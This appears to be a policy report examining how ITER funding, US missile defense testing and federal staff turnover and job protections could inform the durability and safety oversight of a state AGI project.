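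A larger case may decide how much courts can do about cancelled grants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled $16 billion in climate grants in 2025, and in August 2026 an appeals court ruled for the nonprofits that had received them. The administration has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argues that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a program. If the Supreme Court agrees, a future administration could end a project's grants and leave a court to work out the compensation years later. WFTV's *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, an Associated Press report, cites Bob Wagman, who leads the association of lawyers practicing in the Court of Federal Claims. He said it would be bad for the country if the government could support only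 programs that last four years, and gave cancer research as an example of work that needs longer. The justices had not said whether they would take the case, and the nonprofits could not use the money in the meantime.

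## Leaving and rejoining an international project: ITER and US fusion research

The United States helped to start ITER, an international fusion reactor project, in the 1980s. It withdrew in 1998, announced its return in 2003, and signed a 35-year membership agreement in 2006. A year later Congress voted almost no money for the project. The United States withdrew just after a short agreement had expired, but later attempts to leave came during the 35-year one. Comparing them is a rough test of whether a promise to other governments keeps a program going.

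Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms and releases energy. ITER will fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium. The fuel must reach more than 150 million degrees, too hot for any solid container, so magnetic fields hold it inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Construction began in southeastern France in 2010. The reactor is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes the design and the US role in the project.

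### A law without its money and a machine that never ran

The federal fusion budget, adjusted for inflation, grew nearly sixfold between fiscal 1972 and fiscal 1980, while Congress worried about energy supplies. In October 1980 Jimmy Carter signed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for a demonstration power plant before the end of the century. The Energy Department had opposed an earlier version as unrealistically ambitious, Physics Today reported that year.

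In 1979 the department estimated that a plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, or nearly $600 million a year on average. But Congress appropriated only $394 million for fiscal 1981, and no more than $471 million in any later year of the century. These figures come from Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000).

Ronald Reagan took office three months after Carter signed the act, and *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* links the act's failure to Reagan's announcement that the energy crisis was over. But his first budget requested $460 million for fusion, up from Carter's $396 million, while the request for renewable energy research fell from $654 million to $242 million. His fusion requests peaked at $483 million for fiscal 1985 and dropped to $333 million within two years. By then oil prices had fallen, and the department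 was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

The lower budgets ended the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It was designed to hold hot fuel in a 58-meter-long vessel using a different arrangement of magnets, which was the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. The laboratory finished it in 1986 for $372 million, and the department mothballed it shortly after the completion ceremonies without turning it on (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*).

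Reagan's budget had proposed shutting down the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. Pete Stark, a California congressman, objected in February 1986 that people had worked on the machine for close to eight years, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*. The shutdown also had a scientific reason, since the Department of Energy thought tokamaks were more promising. But without running the machine, researchers could not find out how well it worked. Three years later they began removing magnets worth $11 million to test materials for ITER, The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported.

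### Congress takes the United States out

ITER grew out of the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion. Congress first funded the American share of the design in fiscal 1988. In 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and the European partners began a six-year agreement to design the reactor in detail, without committing to build it.

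The new Republican majority in Congress cut fusion funding in 1995, with no change of president. Bill Clinton had requested $366 million for fiscal 1996, and Congress provided $244 million. Rowberg calls this a 40 percent reduction, but the figures in his table show a reduction of one-third. The cut ended plans for a new American tokamak, whose cost the Office of Technology Assessment put at about $700 million. Congress also told the Department of Energy to concentrate on science and expect no budget growth. Rowberg attributes the cut largely to the wish to reduce federal spending, and suspects that the lack of urgency about energy made it easier.

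The ITER design agreement was due to expire on July 21, 1998, and the other partners signed a three-year extension. American officials had been ready to sign for months but held back under pressure from Congress, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998). On September 22, the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, extended American participation by one year on his own signature.

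James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, accused the department of breaking its promise to wait for Congress's agreement. He said the partners had spent more than ten years and $1 billion designing a machine that nobody could afford (AIP's FYI, in *ITER* (1998)). Within a week, House and Senate negotiators told the department not to extend the agreement without written consent from the committees responsible. They allowed $12.2 million to finish the remaining work and close out American participation (instructions reproduced in Fusion Program Notes' *US Fusion Budgets* (1998)).

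Congress drove the withdrawal against the administration's wishes, but there were good reasons to doubt ITER. The partners had put off deciding whether to build it, and advances in tokamak theory had raised new questions about the design. House appropriators also doubted that the tokamak was the best technology. But AIP reported that the department's fusion advisers and the president's science advisers had both recommended staying in ITER or a cheaper version of it. Congress gave the fusion program slightly more that year than Clinton had requested, so it was not trying to save money on fusion as a whole.

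### Bush's return and the missing payment

After the United States left, the remaining partners chose a smaller, cheaper reactor. They had started looking for savings before the withdrawal, so it did not by itself cause the redesign, but losing a partner must have made the original design even harder to afford. The United States also gave up its place in the project while the others were deciding what to build.

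On January 30, 2003, George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the ITER negotiations. Fusion scientists and the National Research Council had recommended it, and Ray Orbach, head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, had lobbied for it for months, according to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003). The department's advisers expected a full partnership to cost about $100 million more a year, AIP reported. Bush had been president for two years by then, so the scientists' support and the cheaper design probably mattered more than the change of president.

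Congress authorized American participation in ITER in 2005. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who supported the project, persuaded the House that year to delay any binding agreement until March 2006 so that its funding could be settled first. House and Senate negotiators dropped the delay (AIP). The United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea signed the agreement in Paris in November 2006, and it took effect on October 24, 2007. The American share was about 9 percent of construction costs, mostly provided as hardware.

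About two months later, the problem Boehlert had wanted to prevent occurred. Bush had requested $160 million for ITER in fiscal 2008, and both the House and Senate appropriations bills had included the full amount (AIP). The final spending law gave nothing for the contribution and $10.7 million for related research, but it gave domestic fusion research $278.5 million before a small general cut, more than the $268 million Bush had requested (Fusion Program Notes, *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding*, 2007). Scientific doubt is a poor explanation for the ITER cut, since both chambers had backed the funding. Congress had to fit most of the government into one bill, and it cut the international project while sparing domestic laboratories.

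The table shows what presidents requested and what Congress provided in several of the years discussed here, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from Rowberg, Fusion Program Notes, Kramer's *US will stay in ITER* (2014), and the Energy Department's budget documents.

| Fiscal year | Purpose | Requested | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | All magnetic fusion research | 483.1 | 440.1 |
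| 1987 | All magnetic fusion research | 333.0 | 345.5 |
| 1996 | All magnetic fusion research | 366.1 | 244.1 |
| 1999 | All magnetic fusion research | 228.2 | 229.8 |
| 2008 | ITER only | 160.0 | 10.7 |
| 2015 | ITER only | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 2026 | Fusion research and ITER | 744.8 | 805.7 |

### What kept the United States in

The ITER agreement did not make Congress pay, but it may have made leaving harder. In April 2008 Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the country might owe $750 million under a default clause (*Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008), by AIP's FYI). The United States remained a member, and its ITER budget recovered to about $180 million (in 2023 dollars) the following year.

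The Senate's spending bill for fiscal 2015 would have ordered the Department of Energy to withdraw from ITER and provided $75 million to close out contracts with American companies. The final law kept the United States in ITER and gave the project the $150 million Barack Obama had requested. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department again advised staying in 2016, but warned that US payments to ITER would hurt other research unless the Office of Science's budget grew faster than inflation.

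In 1998, a committee correctly told the department that the United States had no obligation to ITER after that fiscal year. By 2014 there was a binding agreement, and the United States stayed, which is consistent with the agreement having helped. But in 1998 negotiators from both chambers had agreed to leave, while in 2014 the Senate's plan to withdraw did not make it into the final bill. American companies and laboratories were also building hardware for ITER by then. By the end of 2023 the work had reached 46 states and brought more than $900 million to industry and $500 million to national laboratories. Members of Congress might have defended those contracts without any agreement, though many of the contracts existed because the agreement let countries contribute hardware instead of cash. The Superconducting Super Collider had very little foreign money and never had international commitments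 like these.

An agreement to share safety tests between national AGI projects could weaken in the same way. A new administration might stay in the agreement and send delegates to its meetings but underfund the testing. The other governments might be reluctant to punish it if they wanted its help more than a penalty payment.

### Late hardware and a larger bill

American funding for ITER remained erratic. In 2023 dollars, it fell from $255 million in fiscal 2014 to $62 million in 2017, then rose to $280 million in 2020. Managers who cannot predict next year's budget have trouble ordering large parts that take years to make.

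By May 2024 the United States had delivered 60 percent of its promised hardware. The cooling system was due in fiscal 2029 and the system that injects frozen fuel pellets in 2032, although the original plan was to finish the whole reactor in 2016. In 2023 dollars, the estimated American cost has grown from $2.1–3.2 billion in 2008 to $6.5 billion.

The Congressional Research Service attributes ITER's delays to difficult engineering, management problems, the pandemic and the division of work among so many partners, so Congress is not solely to blame. Replacing beryllium with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall will alone cost about $1 billion. Even a country that had paid on time every year would still be waiting for full operation, which the ITER organization now expects in 2039.

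### The turn to private fusion

While ITER fell behind schedule, private companies raised more than $7 billion to develop fusion, according to a 2024 industry survey. That year, Joe Biden's Energy Department published a new fusion strategy and promised a road map suited to the industry's schedule. Donald Trump's second administration inherited this shift towards private fusion and proposed to pay for it partly by cutting ITER's funding.

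For fiscal 2026 the administration requested less for ITER and more for other fusion research, calling this part of a "reassessment of how ITER fits in the overall U.S. fusion strategy" (Department of Energy, *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*). Congress gave ITER $170.7 million, down from $200 million the year before. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $77.5 million for ITER, a cut of 55 percent, and an increase in other fusion research from $635 million to $678 million (Department of Energy, *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

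The Department of Energy created an Office of Fusion in November 2025 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE looks to invest in nuclear fusion office*). In June 2026 it released its fusion road map, written with input from more than 800 scientists and engineers, which lists what the country needs to commercialize fusion within the next decade. The administration's budget would meanwhile cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million overall (Marshall 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

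The industry this strategy is supposed to help has criticized the budget. ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that funds new energy technology, committed $135 million to commercial fusion in 2026. Andrew Holland, who leads the Fusion Industry Association, complained that one part of the government was increasing fusion funding while another was cutting it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization*. Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, defended the administration's research cuts partly by arguing that private capital was filling the gap. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, replied that China was far ahead in supporting the first commercial-scale plants (Semafor, *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China*, 2026).

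Scientists disagree about whether ITER is still worth the money. In 2024 a panel of the department's fusion advisers rated it "absolutely central", while other researchers expect private companies to reach many of its milestones first. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, four years before ITER is due to operate fully. But companies raising money have reason to be optimistic, and none had yet built a power plant. If they are also late, ITER's results could be more valuable than the current budget suggests.

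The administration has requested much less money for ITER but has not asked Congress to withdraw the United States from the project. The law that reaffirmed American membership in 2020, as amended, authorizes $411 million for ITER in fiscal 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §16312*. That is more than five times what the administration requested. Under the schedule in force in early 2025, the United States would keep making hardware for ITER until December 2035, after the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. In November 2026 the Department of Energy announced another $8.5 million to pair private fusion companies with national laboratories and universities (Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy* (2026)).

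## New goals under a continuing budget: missile defense since 1983

American missile defense has had a budget under every president since Ronald Reagan, but its purpose has changed several times. Reagan wanted to stop a large nuclear attack. George W. Bush wanted to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and Donald Trump's Golden Dome is again supposed to defend against Russia and China. NASA's goals for human spaceflight changed about as often, but NASA could fly its rockets to see whether they worked. No country has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so tests are almost the only evidence that its defenses would stop one. Even so, the program often put deadlines ahead of testing.

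### From Reagan's shield to a limited defense

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a space-based missile defense program to "protect the country from a large-scale nuclear attack", according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). George H. W. Bush's administration proposed a version called Brilliant Pebbles, with 500 to 1,000 interceptors in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*. Every year, Congress gave both presidents less than they requested.

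The table shows selected years from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | President who made the request | Requested | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Reagan | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1988 | Reagan | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1993 | George H. W. Bush | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1994 | Clinton | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 1998 | Clinton | 2.6 | 3.8 |
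| 2001 | Clinton | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2002 | George W. Bush | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 2009 | George W. Bush | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 2010 | Obama | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2016 | Obama | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Bill Clinton's administration redirected Reagan's missile defense project but did not cancel it. The work continued under a new name, the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Congress provided $2.8 billion in fiscal 1994, about a quarter less than the year before, and the same again in 1995. Reason says that the administration ended the project after ten years and $30 billion, but that figure covers only the appropriations for fiscal 1985 to 1993, which add up to $29.5 billion.

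Clinton's administration later planned a ground-based system with two sites, according to CBO. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, Congress provided more than Clinton requested three years in a row, for a total of $10.9 billion against requests of $8.3 billion. In 1998 the Defense Department hired Boeing to develop and integrate the national system, which it later renamed Ground-based Midcourse Defense.

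George W. Bush's first budget request for missile defense was almost twice Clinton's last. His administration created the Missile Defense Agency in January 2002, and that year he ordered the Defense Department to start deploying interceptors in 2004. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) describes the system as a defense against a limited attack by states such as North Korea and Iran.

The system attacks a warhead midway through its flight, while it coasts above the atmosphere. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, then radars track the objects the missile releases and try to distinguish the warhead from decoys and debris. An interceptor rocket flies toward the predicted meeting point and releases a small kill vehicle, which uses sensors and thrusters to steer into the warhead. The two collide at up to 10 kilometers per second, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012).

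In September 2009 Barack Obama replaced the Defense Department's plan to put ground-based interceptors and a large fixed radar in Europe. His plan used SM-3 missiles on ships and at smaller land sites, mainly to protect Europe from Iranian missiles of short to intermediate range. Better versions would follow in four phases between 2011 and 2020. His administration later proposed cancelling two new missile defense programs for which the Missile Defense Agency had not robustly analyzed the alternatives, according to a GAO summary in DefenceTalk's *Missile defense opportunity to refocus on strengthening acquisition management*.

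But Obama also expanded the homeland system he had inherited. In March 2013 his defense secretary announced an increase from 30 interceptors to 44. The agency's total budget still fell by more than 20 percent between 2007 and 2017, according to CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money*.

### Golden Dome

Trump ordered a much larger system on January 27, 2025, a week into his second term. His order called ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles "the most catastrophic threat facing the United States" and cited rival powers' development of new weapons (quoted in Hernandez (2026), *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T*). It also revived the idea of interceptors in space. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, before he left office (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based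 Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The official estimate is now $185 billion, with completion expected by 2035 (MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*).

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that the system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 60 percent of that total, and without them the estimate falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). CBO assumed 7,800 of these interceptors, which together could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that even the full system could not completely counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

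The official and CBO estimates may not cover the same system. The Defense Department has released few design details, so CBO based its estimate on the capabilities listed in Trump's order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, replied that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building" (Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*). The Space Force has given 12 companies agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype space interceptors, but Guetlein has told lawmakers that the program will not produce them if they prove unaffordable. Golden Dome could therefore continue without space interceptors, the part that most distinguishes it from earlier systems.

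Its funding is also uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $400 million through the regular spending bill and another $17.12 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. Guetlein warned that the effort would likely end without the reconciliation money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

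In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding instead. Its members said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The proposal was about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, but far more than it had requested through the regular bill (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). The bill was still a proposal, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*).

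### Why the organization lasted

Missile defense had supporters in Congress who wanted more of it than some presidents did. The homeland system has also kept the same main contractor, Boeing, since 1998, under contracts that the government renewed or replaced in 2001, 2010 and 2011. The government made two of those three awards without competition.

The agency's broad mission also helped. It works on defenses against ballistic missiles of every range, to protect both American cities and troops abroad. A president who disliked one system could usually put more money into another without starting a new agency. The Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, was a single machine, so its opponents in Congress could end the program by defeating that one project.

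Some technology moved from one plan to the next. In 2006, under Bush, the agency began developing a more advanced SM-3 with Japan, and Obama added it to his European plan three years later. Earlier ideas also returned. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization said in June 2001 that it had no plans to revive Brilliant Pebbles, but the Bush administration was soon studying space interceptors again.

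Reuse sometimes created problems. In 2015 the agency began developing a replacement kill vehicle for the homeland interceptors, using commercial parts and components from the SM-3. Defense Daily reported that GAO considered the use of these parts the most significant issue in the kill vehicle's cancellation in 2019. By then the vehicle's cost had more than tripled.

The effects of supporters, a broad mission and reusable technology are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. Foreign missiles also changed over these decades, so not every redirection means that politics overrode technical judgment. A program that kept preparing for the attack Reagan feared might have been less useful against North Korea.

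### Interceptors before test results

Bush's 2004 deadline left the Missile Defense Agency too little time to develop, test and produce an interceptor in sequence, so it did all three at once, a practice GAO calls concurrency. If a test reveals a design flaw, the agency must repair the interceptors it has already built as well as change the design.

The agency fielded some defenses earlier than planned. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported that the agency delivered fewer than intended, exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion, and could not verify how well the defenses worked because flight tests had been delayed. The first interceptors later needed extensive repairs.

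In 2004, before it had finished developing the first version, the agency also committed to building an enhanced interceptor in the same way. The new version failed its first intercept test in January 2010 and a second in December. An investigation concluded that the design did not work as intended. By then the agency had received 12 of the interceptors, including the two it used in the tests.

A passage from GAO's 2012 report, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives the early cost of this decision. A program official expected repairs to the remaining ten interceptors to cost about $18 million each, or $180 million in total. The cost of flight tests to confirm the enhanced version worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. GAO later found that a test failure, which early production made more disruptive, had contributed to a six-and-a-half-year delay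 and a cost increase of about $1.75 billion.

The problems extended beyond one flawed design. After three consecutive test failures, Congress ordered the Defense Department to explain how it would fix the homeland system. The department's answer came seven months late and lacked the detail Congress needed to judge the plan, according to GAO findings reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2020, the Pentagon's own testing office had been saying for more than a decade that there had been too little flight and ground testing to measure how effective the system would be.

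Computer simulations could not fill that gap. Flight tests are too expensive to cover every kind of attack, so the military relies on simulations based on data from the tests it conducts. By 2012 the agency had collected only 15 percent of the critical data its models needed, and it did not expect to finish until between 2017 and 2022. In 2009 testers and military commanders had listed 39 problems that made the models less realistic, and three years later the agency had fully or partly resolved seven of them.

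### Flexibility and audits

According to *Missile Defense* (2012), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the agency has had "a significant amount of flexibility" since 2002 in how it develops and fields its weapons. Flexibility can help engineers respond to a new threat, but it also made the agency harder to hold to its plans. The agency changed its cost and schedule baselines so often that GAO found it extremely difficult, and in many cases impossible, to measure progress against them.

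As part of its oversight, Congress has required GAO to review the program every year since 2002, and by October 2020 GAO had issued 60 reports on missile defense purchases. In 2012 GAO made seven recommendations, and the Defense Department fully accepted six. The seventh was to wait for a report on the cause of an SM-3 interceptor's flight test failure before buying more of the interceptors, and the department would not agree to do so.

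The agency also put a deadline ahead of advice from inside the Pentagon when it developed the replacement kill vehicle. The Pentagon's cost analysts recommended developing several designs for key parts until the agency could confirm that the main design worked. The agency declined because the extra work would probably delay the first deliveries. GAO later found that the agency and its contractors had not adequately dealt with technical risks despite numerous warnings. The agency told GAO that it had followed an approved strategy and had monitored the risks until it was clear that the contractor could not overcome them.

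The agency's practices improved at times. In 2019, shortly before the cancellation, a recovery plan for the kill vehicle prioritized fixing technical problems over meeting a 2023 fielding deadline. But the agency planned to overlap design and production again for the next interceptor, and Congress pressed for delivery before the 2028 target, according to Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024).

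GAO attributes the overlapping work partly to Bush's deadline for the homeland system and partly to Obama's schedule for Europe. These dates may have mattered more than the changes of goal. Test standards fell even though the program had a large and lasting budget.

### Was an early defense worth having?

The argument for fielding interceptors before testing ends is that an attack might come first. An interceptor that works half the time is better than an empty silo, and engineers can improve it later. Supporters of concurrency also argue that it keeps skilled workers together and gets technology into use before it becomes obsolete. Repairs of $180 million cost little compared with the damage from one nuclear warhead.

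This argument is strongest for the first interceptors, which gave the country a limited defense in 2004, when it had none. It is weaker for the enhanced version, which the agency planned to have ready in fiscal 2009. As of 2012, military commanders were not expected to have enough information to decide whether it was operational until at least fiscal 2013. Rushing had not produced a working improvement early, and the repairs took time and money that could have gone toward one.

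Firing several interceptors at each warhead offers less protection than it seems if they share an untested design. Suppose, hypothetically, that each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of hitting if the design is sound. Four then have about a 94 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.5⁴). If there is also a 30 percent chance that a common flaw makes them all miss, the overall chance falls to about 66 percent (0.7 × 0.94). Even 100 interceptors could not raise it above 70 percent. Testing can find a common flaw, which adding interceptors of the same design would not fix.

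The argument for early fielding would be harder to make for a state AGI project. A faulty interceptor does little harm while it sits in a silo, but a faulty AI system could cause damage as soon as people start using it. If a new administration set a deadline too short for the tests, the project's safety reviewers could warn about it every year, as GAO did, but they would need the power to delay deployment to have more effect than GAO had.

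## Turnover of appointees and job protection of career staff

GAO could criticize missile defense year after year partly because its auditors work for Congress, so no president can dismiss them. A program's managers, engineers and testers work for the executive branch or its contractors. If enough of them leave, the program can change even if its budget and the law governing it stay the same. In 2025, the Energy Department's clean energy demonstration office kept its funding, which does not expire, but lost everyone it had hired to check costs independently.

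### What a program loses when people leave

A vacant post slows decisions. An acting official can usually keep routine work going, but has little reason to contest a design or a test date when a permanent successor may soon reverse the decision.

Departing experts also take with them know-how that they never wrote down. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, had this problem when it tried to resume making a classified material code-named Fogbank. GAO reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the original process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem added $69 million to the cost of refurbishing a warhead and delayed the work by at least a year. Those experts had left over many years, but a wave of departures after an election could remove the same kind of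 knowledge in months.

The people who stay may become more cautious about reporting bad news. If testers believe a colleague lost her job for delaying a launch, they may describe the next failed test as a partial success. This effect is hard to measure because withheld warnings aren't recorded.

### Studies of turnover and performance

David Lewis's 2007 article *Testing Pendleton's Premise* compared federal programs run by political appointees with those run by career managers. It used scores out of 100 that George W. Bush's budget office gave more than 600 programs for their design, planning, management and results. Programs run by appointees scored roughly five points lower. The appointees had more education and more varied careers on average, but the career managers had more experience in the bureau and stayed longer, which partly explained their programs' higher scores.

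Bush's own budget office had little reason to mark down his appointees, so political bias probably doesn't explain the five-point gap Lewis found. But presidents may send appointees to bureaus that are already in trouble. Programs also scored higher for clear goals and good paperwork, which are easier to produce for a grant program than for an experimental reactor. Experience in the bureau probably matters at least as much in technical work, but the gap doesn't measure how much worse an appointee would run an AGI project.

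Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and Lewis studied who leaves after an election, using the personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career employees were more likely to leave at the start of a presidential term, particularly from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. They also found some evidence that the vacancies encouraged managers one level below to stay in the hope of promotion. These findings apply fairly directly to technical programs, since the records covered technical agencies too, though the effect may be weaker at an agency with no strong political leaning. Safety researchers who disagreed with a new president about the risks of AGI would be more like the staff of an agency whose views differed from the president's, and private AI companies could offer them much higher pay.

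In 2023 Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu published a study of federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019, which they matched with voter registrations. Appointees changed with the party in power, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. This study and the one by Bolton and his colleagues may both be right, because Bolton's group found the effect among senior staff, who are a small part of the workforce.

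Spenkuch, Teso and Xu then looked at procurement officers, who manage the government's contracts. They compared the same officers before and after a change of president, so that differences in ability would not distort the result. When an officer's politics did not match the president's, cost overruns were 8 percent higher than the average overrun. If contracts ran over budget by 10 percent on average, for example, a $100 million contract would run over by $10.8 million under a mismatched officer, instead of $10 million. The researchers attribute the difference to lower morale.

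The finding is relevant to technology programs because they depend heavily on contracts, but most federal purchases are much simpler than a new rocket. The contract for NASA's second mobile launch tower quadrupled in value for reasons that had little to do with officials' party affiliation. The study gives some support to both sides of the argument about job protection. A president can say that officials who dislike the administration's goals do slightly worse work, but the government would lose their experience if it replaced them after every change of party.

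Brazilian mayors can replace many local employees, including head teachers. In a 2022 study, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where a challenger's party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. A new party brought more staff replacements in several public services. Test scores in town-run schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, scores did not fall at schools outside the mayor's control.

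This is strong evidence that the disruption caused the decline, but it comes from towns where staff had little protection, while American career staff have had much more. A town can replace a teacher more easily than a weapons laboratory can replace a plutonium chemist, so losing staff could do more damage in a technical program.

### Three hundred dismissals at the nuclear weapons agency

On February 13, 2025, less than four weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Energy Department dismissed hundreds of NNSA employees. The Associated Press put the number at up to 350, while the department said it had dismissed fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs. The agency had fewer than 2,000 federal employees, who oversaw tens of thousands of contractors. About 30 percent of the cuts fell on the office at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take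 apart nuclear warheads.

The next day, the agency's acting head withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. Managers had trouble telling people they could return, because some had already lost access to their work email. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, later said he had probably moved too quickly.

The employees dismissed from the nuclear weapons program were on probation, which usually covers the first year or two in a federal job, when staff have few rights to contest a dismissal. A slower procedure might have given someone time to explain what the employees' jobs involved. The department reversed most of the dismissals within about a day, and no accident followed. The example is useful mainly because nobody had proposed to shrink the program. Officials were trying to cut the federal workforce and apparently did not know which jobs the program needed.

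### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

On October 21, 2020, two weeks before he lost reelection, Trump created Schedule F, a class of federal jobs for career staff whose work influenced policy. Agencies could have dismissed staff in this class almost as easily as political appointees, but Joe Biden abolished it on January 22, 2021, before any agency had moved a job into it. In April 2024, his administration added a rule that made such a class harder to create again, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*.

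Trump revived the plan under a new name on the first day of his second term. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the government, issued the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), which took effect on March 9, 2026. OPM received 40,500 comments on its draft, and 94 percent of them opposed it. OPM estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 jobs.

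On June 3, 2026, Trump moved the first jobs into the schedule, affecting only about 8,000 employees. But WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) noted that this tripled the number of people the government can dismiss without giving a reason, since there were already about 4,000 political appointees. The employees lost their protection on the day of the order, and agencies had a week to notify them. They can no longer appeal a dismissal, demotion or suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears most such cases. They keep the status that lets them move to a protected job without competing for it again.

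It is unclear how far the schedule will expand. MeriTalk reported that an administration official said Trump had chosen to focus on the most senior staff and had no plans to add more, but WXXI News reported that the administration had not ruled out adding more.

### Scientific and technical posts

The June order covers some scientists. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) analyzed the order's list of more than 4,800 positions, some held by several people. Most of the titles suggest work in management, budgets, law or personnel. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians, and Bednar could not tell from the list what policy work they did. Some people with a listed title may have kept their protection.

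The list includes the National Institutes of Health's deputy directors for research inside and outside the agency (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). It also includes chief information officers and several jobs that involve cybersecurity or AI (FedScoop, *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*).

Agencies used Schedule Policy/Career unevenly. The White House budget office, with 518 employees, listed 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000, listed 81. The Defense Department, a plausible home for a state AGI project, listed more than 1,600 (FEDagent, *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*).

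An AGI project's safety managers could easily fall within the schedule. The law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections without defining those words. The administration has read them to cover work with unpublished policy proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). A manager who drafts the risk threshold or decides whether a system has passed would probably be covered, though an engineer who only runs tests might not be. Many of the project's experts might work for contractors, in which case civil service rules would not protect them anyway.

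### Poor performance and accountability

The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and that senior officials who obstruct it thwart the voters' choice. OPM head Scott Kupor told reporters that staff could disagree with the president's priorities but not undermine them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*.

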